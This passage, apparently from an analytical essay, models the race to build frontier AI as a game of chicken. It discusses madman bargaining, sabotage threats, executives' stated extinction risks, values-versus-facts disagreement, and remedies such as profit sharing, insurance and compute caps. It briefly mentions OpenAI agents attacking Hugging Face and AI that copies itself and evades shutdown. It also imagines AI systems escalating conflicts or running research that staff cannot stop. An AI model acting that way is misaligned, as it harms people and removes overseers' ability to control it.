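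A few failures don't show that the tactic never works, partly because people use "mad" for very different kinds of leader. McManus sorts them by whether they pursue extreme goals rationally or fail to weigh consequences at all, and by whether they seem mad about one issue or about everything. Each of her four case studies fits one combination:

| How the leader seemed to opponents | Mad about one issue | Mad about everything |
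|---|---|---|
| Rational, with extreme goals | Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland | Saddam Hussein |
| Not weighing consequences | Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus argues that rational leaders with extreme goals on one issue do best when they bargain over that issue. Opponents can believe the threat and still hope that a concession will satisfy the leader. In 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. When he occupied Prague six months later, they stopped believing that concessions would satisfy him. McManus notes that other factors affected all four of her cases, so the cases make her argument plausible but don't prove it.

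McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the theory statistically. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed, then examined whether other countries started fewer military disputes with leaders who seemed mad, and whether the other side backed down when those leaders started a dispute. McManus (2020) republished all the results after finding an error in her measure of relative military power.

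The corrected data on the first question cover 62,384 observations of how one leader treated another in a given year. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets of disputes as leaders with none. The estimated coefficient for a strong reputation was about five times as large as for a slight one. A reputation for madness therefore seems to have attracted disputes.

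Very few leaders had a strong reputation for madness, and Saddam Hussein had a large influence on the estimate, appearing in 12 of the 20 observations that affected it most. The result held when McManus removed the highest madness scores. She measured each reputation in the year before the dispute, but a leader may seem mad because he is already quarrelling with other countries, and controls for recent disputes may not fully remove that problem.

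The analysis of the second question covers 759 disputes, and the target responded with military action in 42 per cent of them. Targets were more likely to respond when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, but that finding is based on only about 14 disputes. A slight reputation for madness had no clear effect overall, but it made a response less likely when the leader's country had less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

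McManus's explanation is that opponents don't trust a madman to keep the peace. If they expect him to attack later even if they concede, they gain little by conceding now. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of related research, likewise concludes that apparent madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less so. A powerful madman is more dangerous to leave alone, which would explain why a strong reputation for madness did more harm in these disputes when the leader's country was stronger. But on the first question, madness did more harm to weaker countries, so this explanation has only mixed support.

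If these results carry over to AI, a leading developer would gain less by seeming mad than one that was behind would. But countries in a military dispute can usually see much of each other's forces, and most disputes end without catastrophe. An AI race may differ in both respects.

### The cost at home

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found more evidence that appearing reckless works than most earlier research had. In five survey experiments, apparent madness gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but significantly hurt the leader politically at home. Survey respondents don't face the consequences that a government does, so the foreign advantage may be larger or smaller in a real crisis.

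The domestic costs can also weaken the threat abroad. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* gives an example from 2025. Donald Trump imposed tariffs that would also hurt Americans, and several governments offered concessions. But after an outcry from voters and businesses, he paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before making any deals. He later cut those on China from 145 to 30 per cent, again temporarily, without getting any specific, substantial concession. Foreign governments had learned that he would retreat when the costs at home rose.

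Advisers can also stop a leader from acting recklessly. In 2017, Trump told his trade negotiator to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" from a trade agreement. When Trump was about to pull out, his chief economic adviser reportedly took the withdrawal letter from his desk. An opponent who expects advisers to step in has less reason to fear a leader who seems reckless.

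Nixon tried to avoid political damage at home by keeping his act secret from the American public. An AI company would struggle to do the same, because it would need to seem reckless to rivals but careful to regulators, customers and its own staff, and they all read the same news. Coxon's resignation post showed how widely a worried employee's complaint can spread. A company that frightened its rivals might also lead a government to shut it down.

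### Why an AI rival might not give way

In the original game, a developer that gives way is safe. In an AI race, it may not be, because the other developer could cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose a lone racer causes disaster with probability q and two racers cause it with probability d. If two racers avoid disaster, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth 3 on average. Giving way is then worth 2(1 − q), joining the race is worth 3(1 − d), and the rival gives way only if d is high enough:

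| Risk with one racer (q) | The rival gives way if the risk with two (d) is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |

If one developer racing creates a 10 per cent risk and two racing create a 20 per cent risk, a rival gets 1.8 by giving way and 2.4 by joining. It therefore joins, as does any rival that merely believes the other developer will race. Each developer then gets 2.4 instead of the 3 it could have had if both had held back, because one of them tried to look unstoppable. Polborn's model is the extreme case because it sets d equal to q.

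A developer that wants its rival to give way should look certain to continue but also careful, because looking careless gives the rival a reason to race. Suppose that only the winner's system is dangerous, and the rival thinks the developer's system would cause disaster 40 per cent of the time and its own 10 per cent. Giving way is then worth 1.2 to the rival, while joining the race is worth 2.4 because it offers an even chance of being first with a safer system. A developer that looks both determined and careful resembles McManus's rational leader with one extreme goal. This is hard to achieve, because promising never to stop also means promising to ignore bad test results.

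Looking too cautious also has disadvantages. Payne discusses a self-driving car with cartoon eyes that watch pedestrians. If people were certain that such cars would always stop, they would step into the road whenever they liked, and the eyes make them a little less certain. Similarly, a developer that always paused when a rival sped up would reward the rival for speeding up. Promising to hold back only while rivals also hold back removes that reward, but if they speed up anyway, the developer has to choose between giving way and joining a dangerous race.

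AI developers also mostly can't see each other, unlike the drivers in a game of chicken. A developer could announce that it was racing and quietly spend six months on safety, or announce a pause and carry on in secret. Rivals will therefore discount both announcements. They may pay more attention to costly actions they can observe, such as building data centres, but a data centre is just as useful to a careful developer as to a reckless one.

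Developers may one day be able to make backing down impossible by automating their decisions, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. Payne imagines military AI systems that can escalate a conflict on their own. A commander who switched one on and couldn't interfere afterwards would pose a frightening threat, provided the enemy hadn't done the same. Two such systems might keep escalating, since they wouldn't feel fear as people do. An AI company that let its systems run their own research, with no way for staff to stop them, would be making a similar commitment.

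### What AI actors have signalled

Trump's refusal in September 2026 to put "brakes" on American AI is the clearest public signal that an AI actor won't stop. In Ellsberg's terms, he has put up a small forfeit, because he would lose some face by slowing down. But the refusal isn't binding, and the tariff episode showed that Trump may reverse a policy when its downsides become clear.

China doesn't seem to have given way. The Qiushi essay published two months later didn't propose slowing down, although one essay is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

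Trump may have been stating his intentions rather than bargaining, since he also called the warnings a hoax. In a game of chicken, sincere disbelief works much like a low fear of disaster, because someone who thinks a joint race is safe will race whatever the rival does. A leader who believes the warnings could therefore pretend not to. This would probably do less political damage at home than seeming indifferent to extinction, and a rival would find it hard to distinguish from sincere disbelief. Nothing Trump has said shows that he is pretending.

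AI companies have more often signalled that they would give way. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a suitable rival that was close to success, and Anthropic has said it would stop if it thought nobody could build AI safely.

A company that thought it was playing chicken would have reason to hide the conditions under which it would yield, since rivals could use them to make it yield. Companies that disclose these conditions may care more about what regulators, customers and staff think of them, or may expect rivals to match recklessness instead of yielding to it. Rivals also couldn't count on a company's promise to yield if that company judges for itself whether the conditions have been met.

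### Threatening sabotage

A developer or government that faces a reckless rival could threaten to wreck the rival's project instead of racing against it. Suppose a wrecked project is worth 1 to its owner, while a successful one is still worth 4. If sabotage works with probability z, racing alone is worth 4 − 3z, so holding back, which is worth 3, is better when z is above one-third. The same threshold applies to the developer that values disaster at 2.5, because sabotage makes it less likely to win, which it cares about even though it may not fear disaster.

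Sabotage can also work against a developer that has bound itself to race, like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown out the steering wheel. The developer won't respond to threats, but an attack on its computers could still stop it.

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. If letting the rival win is worth 2 and stopping it is worth 2.5, a government has reason to carry out the threat. But if the sabotage might start a war worth 0, a 20 per cent chance of war cancels the gain. Such a threat could easily become a real conflict, since Bauschard worries that a rival facing total defeat might attack the leader's data centres.

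A threat of sabotage also gives all developers, even careful ones, a reason to hide their progress. Governments would then know less about which projects were dangerous, and might attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. A developer that expected an attack might also hurry to finish first.

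## Whether the disagreement is really about values and not about facts

Suppose the head of an AI company says that AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and keeps building it. The leader might find that risk acceptable, as many people would conclude. The leader might also privately think the risk is much lower, and have named a high number to impress investors or encourage regulation. Or the leader might find the risk appalling but expect a rival to take it anyway.

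What the leader does can't settle which of these is true. With no rival, an actor goes ahead when the catastrophe probability p is below 1 − 1/G. If a rival with a catastrophe probability of q will otherwise build the system, the limit is 1 − (1 − q)R/G, where R is the value of the rival's safe success. Going ahead shows only that p is below the limit, and outsiders know neither number. Here are three leaders who all say 20 per cent and all go ahead:

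| Leader | Risk the leader believes in | G | Rival | Highest risk the leader would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts high risk | 20% | 1.5 | None | 33% |
| Privately thinks the risk is low | 3% | 1.05 | None | 4.8% |
| Expects a rival to take the same risk | 20% | 1.05 | R = 0.9 | 31% |

The leader who expects a rival to go ahead might even add to the danger. If joining the race gives an even chance of being first and brings the total risk to 20 per cent, joining is worth 0.78, which is more than staying out is worth whenever the rival alone would create a risk above about 13 per cent. A leader who would refuse a 5 per cent risk with no rival may therefore add nearly seven percentage points to a risk that already exists.

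The number a leader states usually isn't p, either, because p is the risk from one system and leaders tend to talk about AI as a whole over many years. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but called the risk from existing models "low". He was worried about later models that might improve themselves. A company could share his estimate and keep developing today's models without yet accepting a 10 per cent risk, as long as it would stop in time.

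### Leaders who state a risk and continue

The figures below for Elon Musk and Dario Amodei come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hubinger's comes from Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his odds in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

| Person | Stated risk | When | Reason for continuing |
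|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | By September 2026 | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Authoritarian states might build AI first |
| Sam Altman | A warning, without a number | September 2026 | Thought in 2015 that nobody could stop AI |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade | September 2026 | Believes Anthropic is trying its best |
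| Holden Karnofsky | About 50% that things go badly if humanity stays reckless | July 2025 | Rivals would race on without Anthropic |
| Joe Carlsmith | "Double-digit" | 2025 | Thinks the world is better off with Anthropic |

These estimates don't all cover the same outcomes. Amodei's could include disasters that people survive, while Hubinger's covers only the death of all humans. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (The Irish Times (2026)). He still favoured pushing ahead, so his reason was not that he thought the danger was shrinking.

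Carlsmith is the clearest example of why a person's job is a poor guide to their risk tolerance. In the post announcing his move to Anthropic, he wrote that the benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the risk of any company building superintelligence, Anthropic included. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he expects leading companies to have unusual opportunities to do good, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He added that working there could be right even if the company did more harm than good, as long as his own work helped.

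Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks some of his competitors do have different values. He told Wiblin that many people in AI don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. He suspects that some would happily take a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world along with a 10 per cent chance of owning the most successful business ever. If nothing changes the other 80 per cent of the time, anyone who accepts that bet has a G above 2. But Karnofsky named nobody who would accept it, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic, since his wife is its president.

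It makes little difference to Karnofsky's own decision whether his competitors don't believe in the risk or don't care about it, because either way they would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The distinction matters more to anyone who hopes to change their minds, because good evidence of danger might persuade a competitor who doesn't believe in the risk, but not one who already believes in it and doesn't care.

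Critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. The dozens of people at the companies whom the Axios reporters spoke to over several months also sounded increasingly frightened. If leaders are understating their estimates, any who are going ahead for the benefits alone must accept more risk than they state publicly.

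A risk estimate may also be too vague to reveal a preference. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess" (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)). CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, and someone who counts every possible star would put it at four in six, although both have the same information. Similarly, a company leader might say 20 per cent because they can't rule it out, but act on the much smaller risk that they consider well supported.

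### What people disagree about when they study the question together

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

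| Median forecast | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

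The debate itself seems to have changed few minds. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how likely it was to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

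All of these are disagreements about facts and predictions. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed about the probability and asked them to discuss it, so the study could hardly have found that the participants differed mainly in risk tolerance. The researchers didn't estimate how much of the disagreement came from values, though they noted that some participants might not mind AI displacing humans.

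Several sceptics also seemed to have a low tolerance for risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. If everyone in the study would accept a risk of up to 0.28 per cent, the limit Growiec and Prettner calculated in their main case, the median sceptic would go ahead and the median worried expert would refuse, even though they had the same values.

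The estimates are also from 2023. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. OpenAI's agents arguably provided one when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so some of the sceptics may be more worried now.

### Evidence from public arguments and surveys

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. The models broke each argument into its premises, then traced disagreements between optimists and pessimists to the premises where they began. Across thousands of pairs of arguments about existential risk, 40 per cent of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat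 extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in premises that an argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated, which could bring out values that podcast guests may have left unsaid. The method can also find disagreements about values where they are common. They made up a third of the disagreements when guests argued about AI companions. Koçak and colleagues add that experts in the 2023 collaboration had plenty of time to reveal conflicting values. This is a weaker defence, because those experts were there to discuss probabilities.

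The 11 per cent also doesn't measure how much values matter to decisions. As actors A and B show, a single difference in values can reverse a decision. The guests were mostly arguing about whether AI is dangerous, so they disagreed mostly about facts. They might have disagreed more about values if Fridman had asked each of them how much danger was acceptable.

Estimates of the risk vary enough to explain many different choices, even among people with the same values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent on one question about extinction or a similar disaster in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If all the researchers had actor A's limit of 4.8 per cent, at least half would refuse to go ahead and many of the others would accept.

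Some of this variation may come from ignorance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the dangers may have made the better-informed experts more worried, but experts who were already worried may also have read more about safety.

The best evidence that values differ is a survey of 933 Australians. Half of them wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). By Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, the extra years alone would justify a 33 per cent risk for someone with 40 years left. The question specified both the risk and the benefits, so different estimates of the danger shouldn't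 explain why people answered differently. However, some respondents may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits.

Noetel compares the most risk the public would accept with forecasters' estimates of the risk, which range from 2 to 12 per cent by 2100. No published survey seems to have asked the same AI experts both how large they think the risk is and how much they would accept. Such a survey would show much more directly why they disagree about going ahead.

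### How preferences can change beliefs

Someone who wants to build AI has a motive to believe that it is safe, and money can add to that motive. According to Carlsmith, owning shares in an AI company might bias an employee's judgement of the danger, or it might make a risky decision better for the employee than for the world. In the formula, the bias lowers p and the financial gain raises G. Both make the employee more willing to go ahead, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart.

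Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly for the sake of donations, financial security and his family. In the comments, another Anthropic employee said that owning shares had very little effect on their judgement, and that colleagues' opinions and a secure, high-status job probably mattered more. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

If owning shares made people underestimate the danger, senior staff, who usually own the most, should be the least worried. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, reports the opposite: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That is one person's impression of the industry, but the leaders' public estimates also suggest that they haven't convinced themselves the risk is tiny.

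Wishful thinking could instead affect the belief that others would build AI anyway, or that one's own company makes the race safer. A person who believes either can admit that the danger is large and still keep working with a clear conscience. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both rely on such beliefs. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so wishful thinking about it is hard to correct.

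Aaronson is unusually open about how his values affect his view of the danger. Bullies and school officials made his childhood miserable, and he has spent his life opposing people who fear the intelligence of others. Worrying about an AI because it is much cleverer than humans feels to him like joining the bullies, and he calls this "my emotional answer" to why he isn't terrified. He also believes that knowledge tends to make people better, so he doubts that a superintelligent AI would pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. That is a prediction about AI, although it fits his values very well, and he defends it with evidence, such as his claim that education has widened people's sympathies and helped to end slavery.

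People who are worried about AI can be biased too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent. When someone benefits from a belief, that is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

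### When a difference in values disappears

Some critics say they agree with AI company leaders about the risk, and that the leaders are evil for being willing to take it. In calling them evil, the critics assume that the risk would go away if a company stopped. Carlsmith agrees with these critics that the risk is unacceptable, and he supports a well-designed global ban on superintelligence until people know much better how to build it safely. He and the critics still disagree about whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

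Whether Anthropic's presence raises or lowers the total risk is a question of fact. Even someone who wouldn't accept any risk for the sake of AI's benefits should want Anthropic to stay if its presence reduces the risk from 21 to 20 per cent, and to leave if its presence raises the risk from 19 to 20 per cent. Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point in such a risk, so people with the same values can easily disagree about whether Anthropic should stay.

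The common comparison to boarding a dangerous plane has the same problem. Axios notes that almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But a passenger can avoid the danger by refusing to board, while a developer who leaves the race can still die in a disaster that someone else causes.

In a passage quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky explained when he would pause if he ran an AI company. He would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, he would ask whether a pause might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or whether they would just laugh and carry on. His decision in those cases depends largely on how he expects others to react, so someone with the same risk tolerance but different expectations might pause much sooner.

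Even one person's limit on acceptable risk can seem to change with the question. In the Australian survey, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Yet only half refused a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe when the benefits were large and specific, so at least 44 per cent expected the safety of aviation but did not rule out a far greater risk. Many people who ask for near-perfect safety may be assuming that they would have to give up little to get it.

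But spelling out the alternatives doesn't remove every disagreement. The Australians gave different answers even when they all considered the same risk and benefits, and a successionist would still disagree with someone who sees no value in a world without humans.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three leaders who all said 20 per cent would behave differently if their rivals verifiably stopped, and if evidence then convinced them that the risk really was 20 per cent:

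| Leader | Rivals stop | Rivals stop and the leader accepts that the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts high risk | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Privately thinks the risk is low | Goes ahead | Stops |
| Expected a rival to take the same risk | Stops | Stops |

Company leaders' calls in September 2026 for slower development are weaker evidence than such a test would provide. A leader who accepts high risk might still welcome a slowdown that made everyone safer, and calling for one requires little sacrifice. A leader's commitment to stop completely whenever rivals did, with inspectors to check, would reveal more.

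Researchers could also ask AI experts how likely they think catastrophe is, what risk they would accept for a specific set of benefits if nobody else were building AI, and what they expect rivals to do. If experts agreed on the likelihood of catastrophe and on what rivals would do, but those who would accept more risk were more willing to go ahead, their disagreement would probably be about values. The answers would need to be anonymous, since some experts might otherwise say what their employers wanted to hear.

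Researchers could test for wishful thinking by checking whether people's estimates change when their interests do. Carlsmith published many of his views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. But if he became less worried, it might be because he learned something reassuring inside the company. A fairer test would compare employees who had the same information but were paid differently, some in shares and some in cash. The company would have to assign the pay at random, because people who refuse shares may already be more worried than their colleagues.

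## What can restrain the actor who most wants to win

A warning about AI changes someone's decision only if it raises their estimate of the risk above their threshold. A rise from 3 to 10 per cent would stop actor A but not B or C, and a rise from 20 to 40 per cent would stop only B. In Polborn's model, the most eager developer sets the risk for everyone, so warnings may persuade many people but not the developer whose decision matters most.

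### Whether better information would be enough

Some writers think racing is a mistake even by the racers' own standards. If they are right, better information should stop the racers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing countries sacrifice safety, make their opponents more likely to race, and may overestimate what they would gain. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also disputes the arms-race argument for building AI, and lets readers enter their own estimates of how likely doom is to see what follows.

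Suppose developers A and B learn that one developer racing alone creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and that two create a 20 per cent risk. Both value catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe success at 0.9, but A values its own safe success at 1.05 and B values its own at 1.5. Each would have an even chance of winning if both raced. If the other is already racing, staying out has an expected value of 0.81 for either developer. Joining is worth 0.78 to A, so A stays out, and 0.96 to B, so B joins. The combined risk would have to be above 32.5 per cent to deter B.

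In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both race if that risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high, while in between either outcome is possible. For example, suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 5 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Both firms would be better off slowing down together if racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent, though each might still be tempted to race ahead of the other.

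In this model, firms that learn the danger is high may stop racing, and they find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The research organisation RAND likewise expects incentives to favour speed until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers.

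In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms lose everything they care about in a disaster, whereas successionists and people who dread a rival's victory have less to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Restraining such people would require changing what they gain by winning or what they can do.

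### Why firms may race at an expected loss

Incentives can keep firms racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the industry's resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

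Dziuda gives the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. Doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a firm and doom is worth −3 to every firm. If the risk of doom is 30 per cent, the winner can expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2. Every firm would prefer the outcome where nobody reaches AGI, which is worth 0, but a firm that lets a rival win can expect −0.9. With these numbers, the market reaches its critical size when competition pushes the risk of doom past 25 per cent.

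Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may therefore support rules that bind them all, because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, however, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Both could be right, since a rule that makes the race safer may also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

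Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four policies can help in some circumstances. The first is consolidation, because firms spend less of their resources on speed when there are fewer of them. Polborn's earlier model gave the opposite result for races between two or more developers, so the best number of firms is uncertain. It also matters who remains, because B would have time to make its system safer if it were the only developer left, but might not use that time if it was impatient.

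Limits on computing power and other resources delay AGI, but they don't always make it safer. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk of doom because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical market size, extra resources increase the risk, so limits help. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

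A firm can also commit to moving slowly, and in this model its competitors respond by slowing down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less optimistic result with a model in which laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If one of three laboratories slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving laboratory gets anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up. With four laboratories, the prize must be worth more than eight times what each survivor gets anyway. A commitment also has to last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist said that it wouldn't help for Anthropic to stop if rivals continued.

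A government could start its own project and put safety ahead of speed. This could be a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But the government would have to resist the temptation to race, and a president as keen to stay ahead as Trump might turn the project into another competitor.

### Sharing the prize

Developers would have less reason to hurry if losing were worth nearly as much as winning. One way to do this is a windfall clause, in which companies promise to share any extraordinarily large profits they make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to a race like the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

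Gan's formulas show how much sharing might achieve. In his main scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Half of the industry's value goes to the winner as a prize, and the laboratories divide the rest equally. If they also agreed to divide some of the prize equally, the risk would fall:

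| Rule | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Winner keeps the whole prize | 75% |
| Laboratories share half the prize | 49% |
| Laboratories share the whole prize | 12% |
| All laboratories follow the pace that is best for them jointly | 6% |

Some excess risk remains even when the laboratories share the whole prize, because each ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate of the actual risk. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. He therefore assumes that a commercial prize drives the race, and his results show only what sharing could do if that is true.

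The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that money is the main motive. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he argues that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk already have plenty of it, and that each sincerely believes his own company would serve the world best and that the others can't be trusted. Sharing profits would do little to change that. Take two developers in Polborn's model, with a decisiveness of 3 and a highest value of winning of 0.1, so that the risk is 6.7 per cent. If money accounts for half of what the more eager developer would gain by winning, sharing all the profits lowers the risk to 3.5 per cent. If money accounts for only a tenth, the risk is still 6.1 per cent. (This assumes that the other developer cares mostly about money.)

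Someone who fears how a rival would use AI would find shared control more reassuring than shared profits. Gan considers an extreme version, in which every laboratory immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable. No laboratory could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly. This would restrain even a leader who cared only about being first. But a laboratory that kept some research secret could regain a lead, and foreign rivals could use what the others published. The leaders who trust their competitors least would be the least willing to publish.

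### Liability and insurance

Governments can also make developers pay for the harm they cause. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even for smaller disasters the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak. Suppose an AI disaster killed a million people. At Jones's figure of $10 million per American life, the harm would be $10 trillion, and a company worth $2 trillion could pay only a fifth of it. If a hasty release added a 1 per cent chance of this disaster, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the company's owners would expect to lose only $20 billion.

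*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that many companies probably worry more about falling behind than about rare lawsuits. It proposes compulsory insurance, because insurers would demand minimum precautions and don't face the same choice between safety and other research. Companies would also pay in advance, which could change their behaviour before anything goes wrong. But an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay the claim.

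A government could charge developers a fee for the risk they create, if officials could agree on an estimate of that risk. But a founder with rich investors might decide that winning is worth the fee.

### Trades between people who want different things

Differences in values help keep the race going, but they also make trades possible. Suppose A and B are racing at a combined risk of 10 per cent, with even chances of winning. A cares mostly about safety, while B badly wants to be first and values its own success at 1.5. A offers to drop out if B uses the extra time to lower the risk to 3 per cent and shares the benefits. Sharing raises the value of B's success from 0.9 to 1 for A and lowers it from 1.5 to 1.4 for B.

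| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| B goes first, carefully, and shares the benefits | 0.97 | 1.36 |

Both are better off by their own values, and neither has to persuade the other to change them. But once A has dropped out, B could keep all the benefits and get 1.46. A would therefore want a binding contract, and would be wise to keep its staff and computers until B had passed the safety tests.

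People could make other trades of this kind. Someone who wants superintelligence soon because it might cure ageing could accept a delay in return for a large increase in funding for ordinary medical research. A successionist who mainly wants more conscious minds to exist could support human survival in return for a promise that AIs will later have a place alongside humans. Someone who considers any compromise a betrayal would refuse either trade, and a leader who cares about rank might refuse because the other side gains too much.

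*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would help laboratories share computing power and data, for a fee. The total fees would cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that sharing allows. Laboratories that shared without the intermediary would lose access to future deals. This threat would be weakest near the end of the race, when a laboratory about to win has little use for future deals. An alternative, paying developers directly to slow down, gives every developer a reason to seem eager to race.

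### Limits that apply whatever the motive

A cap on speed, computing power or risk can work without changing what anyone wants, but it has to limit the right thing. If a government made each laboratory in Gan's scenario use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the laboratories would respond by raising the share they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would then fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. The AI Futures Project thinks a government could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent by capping each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises the project's wider plan, which also sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research.

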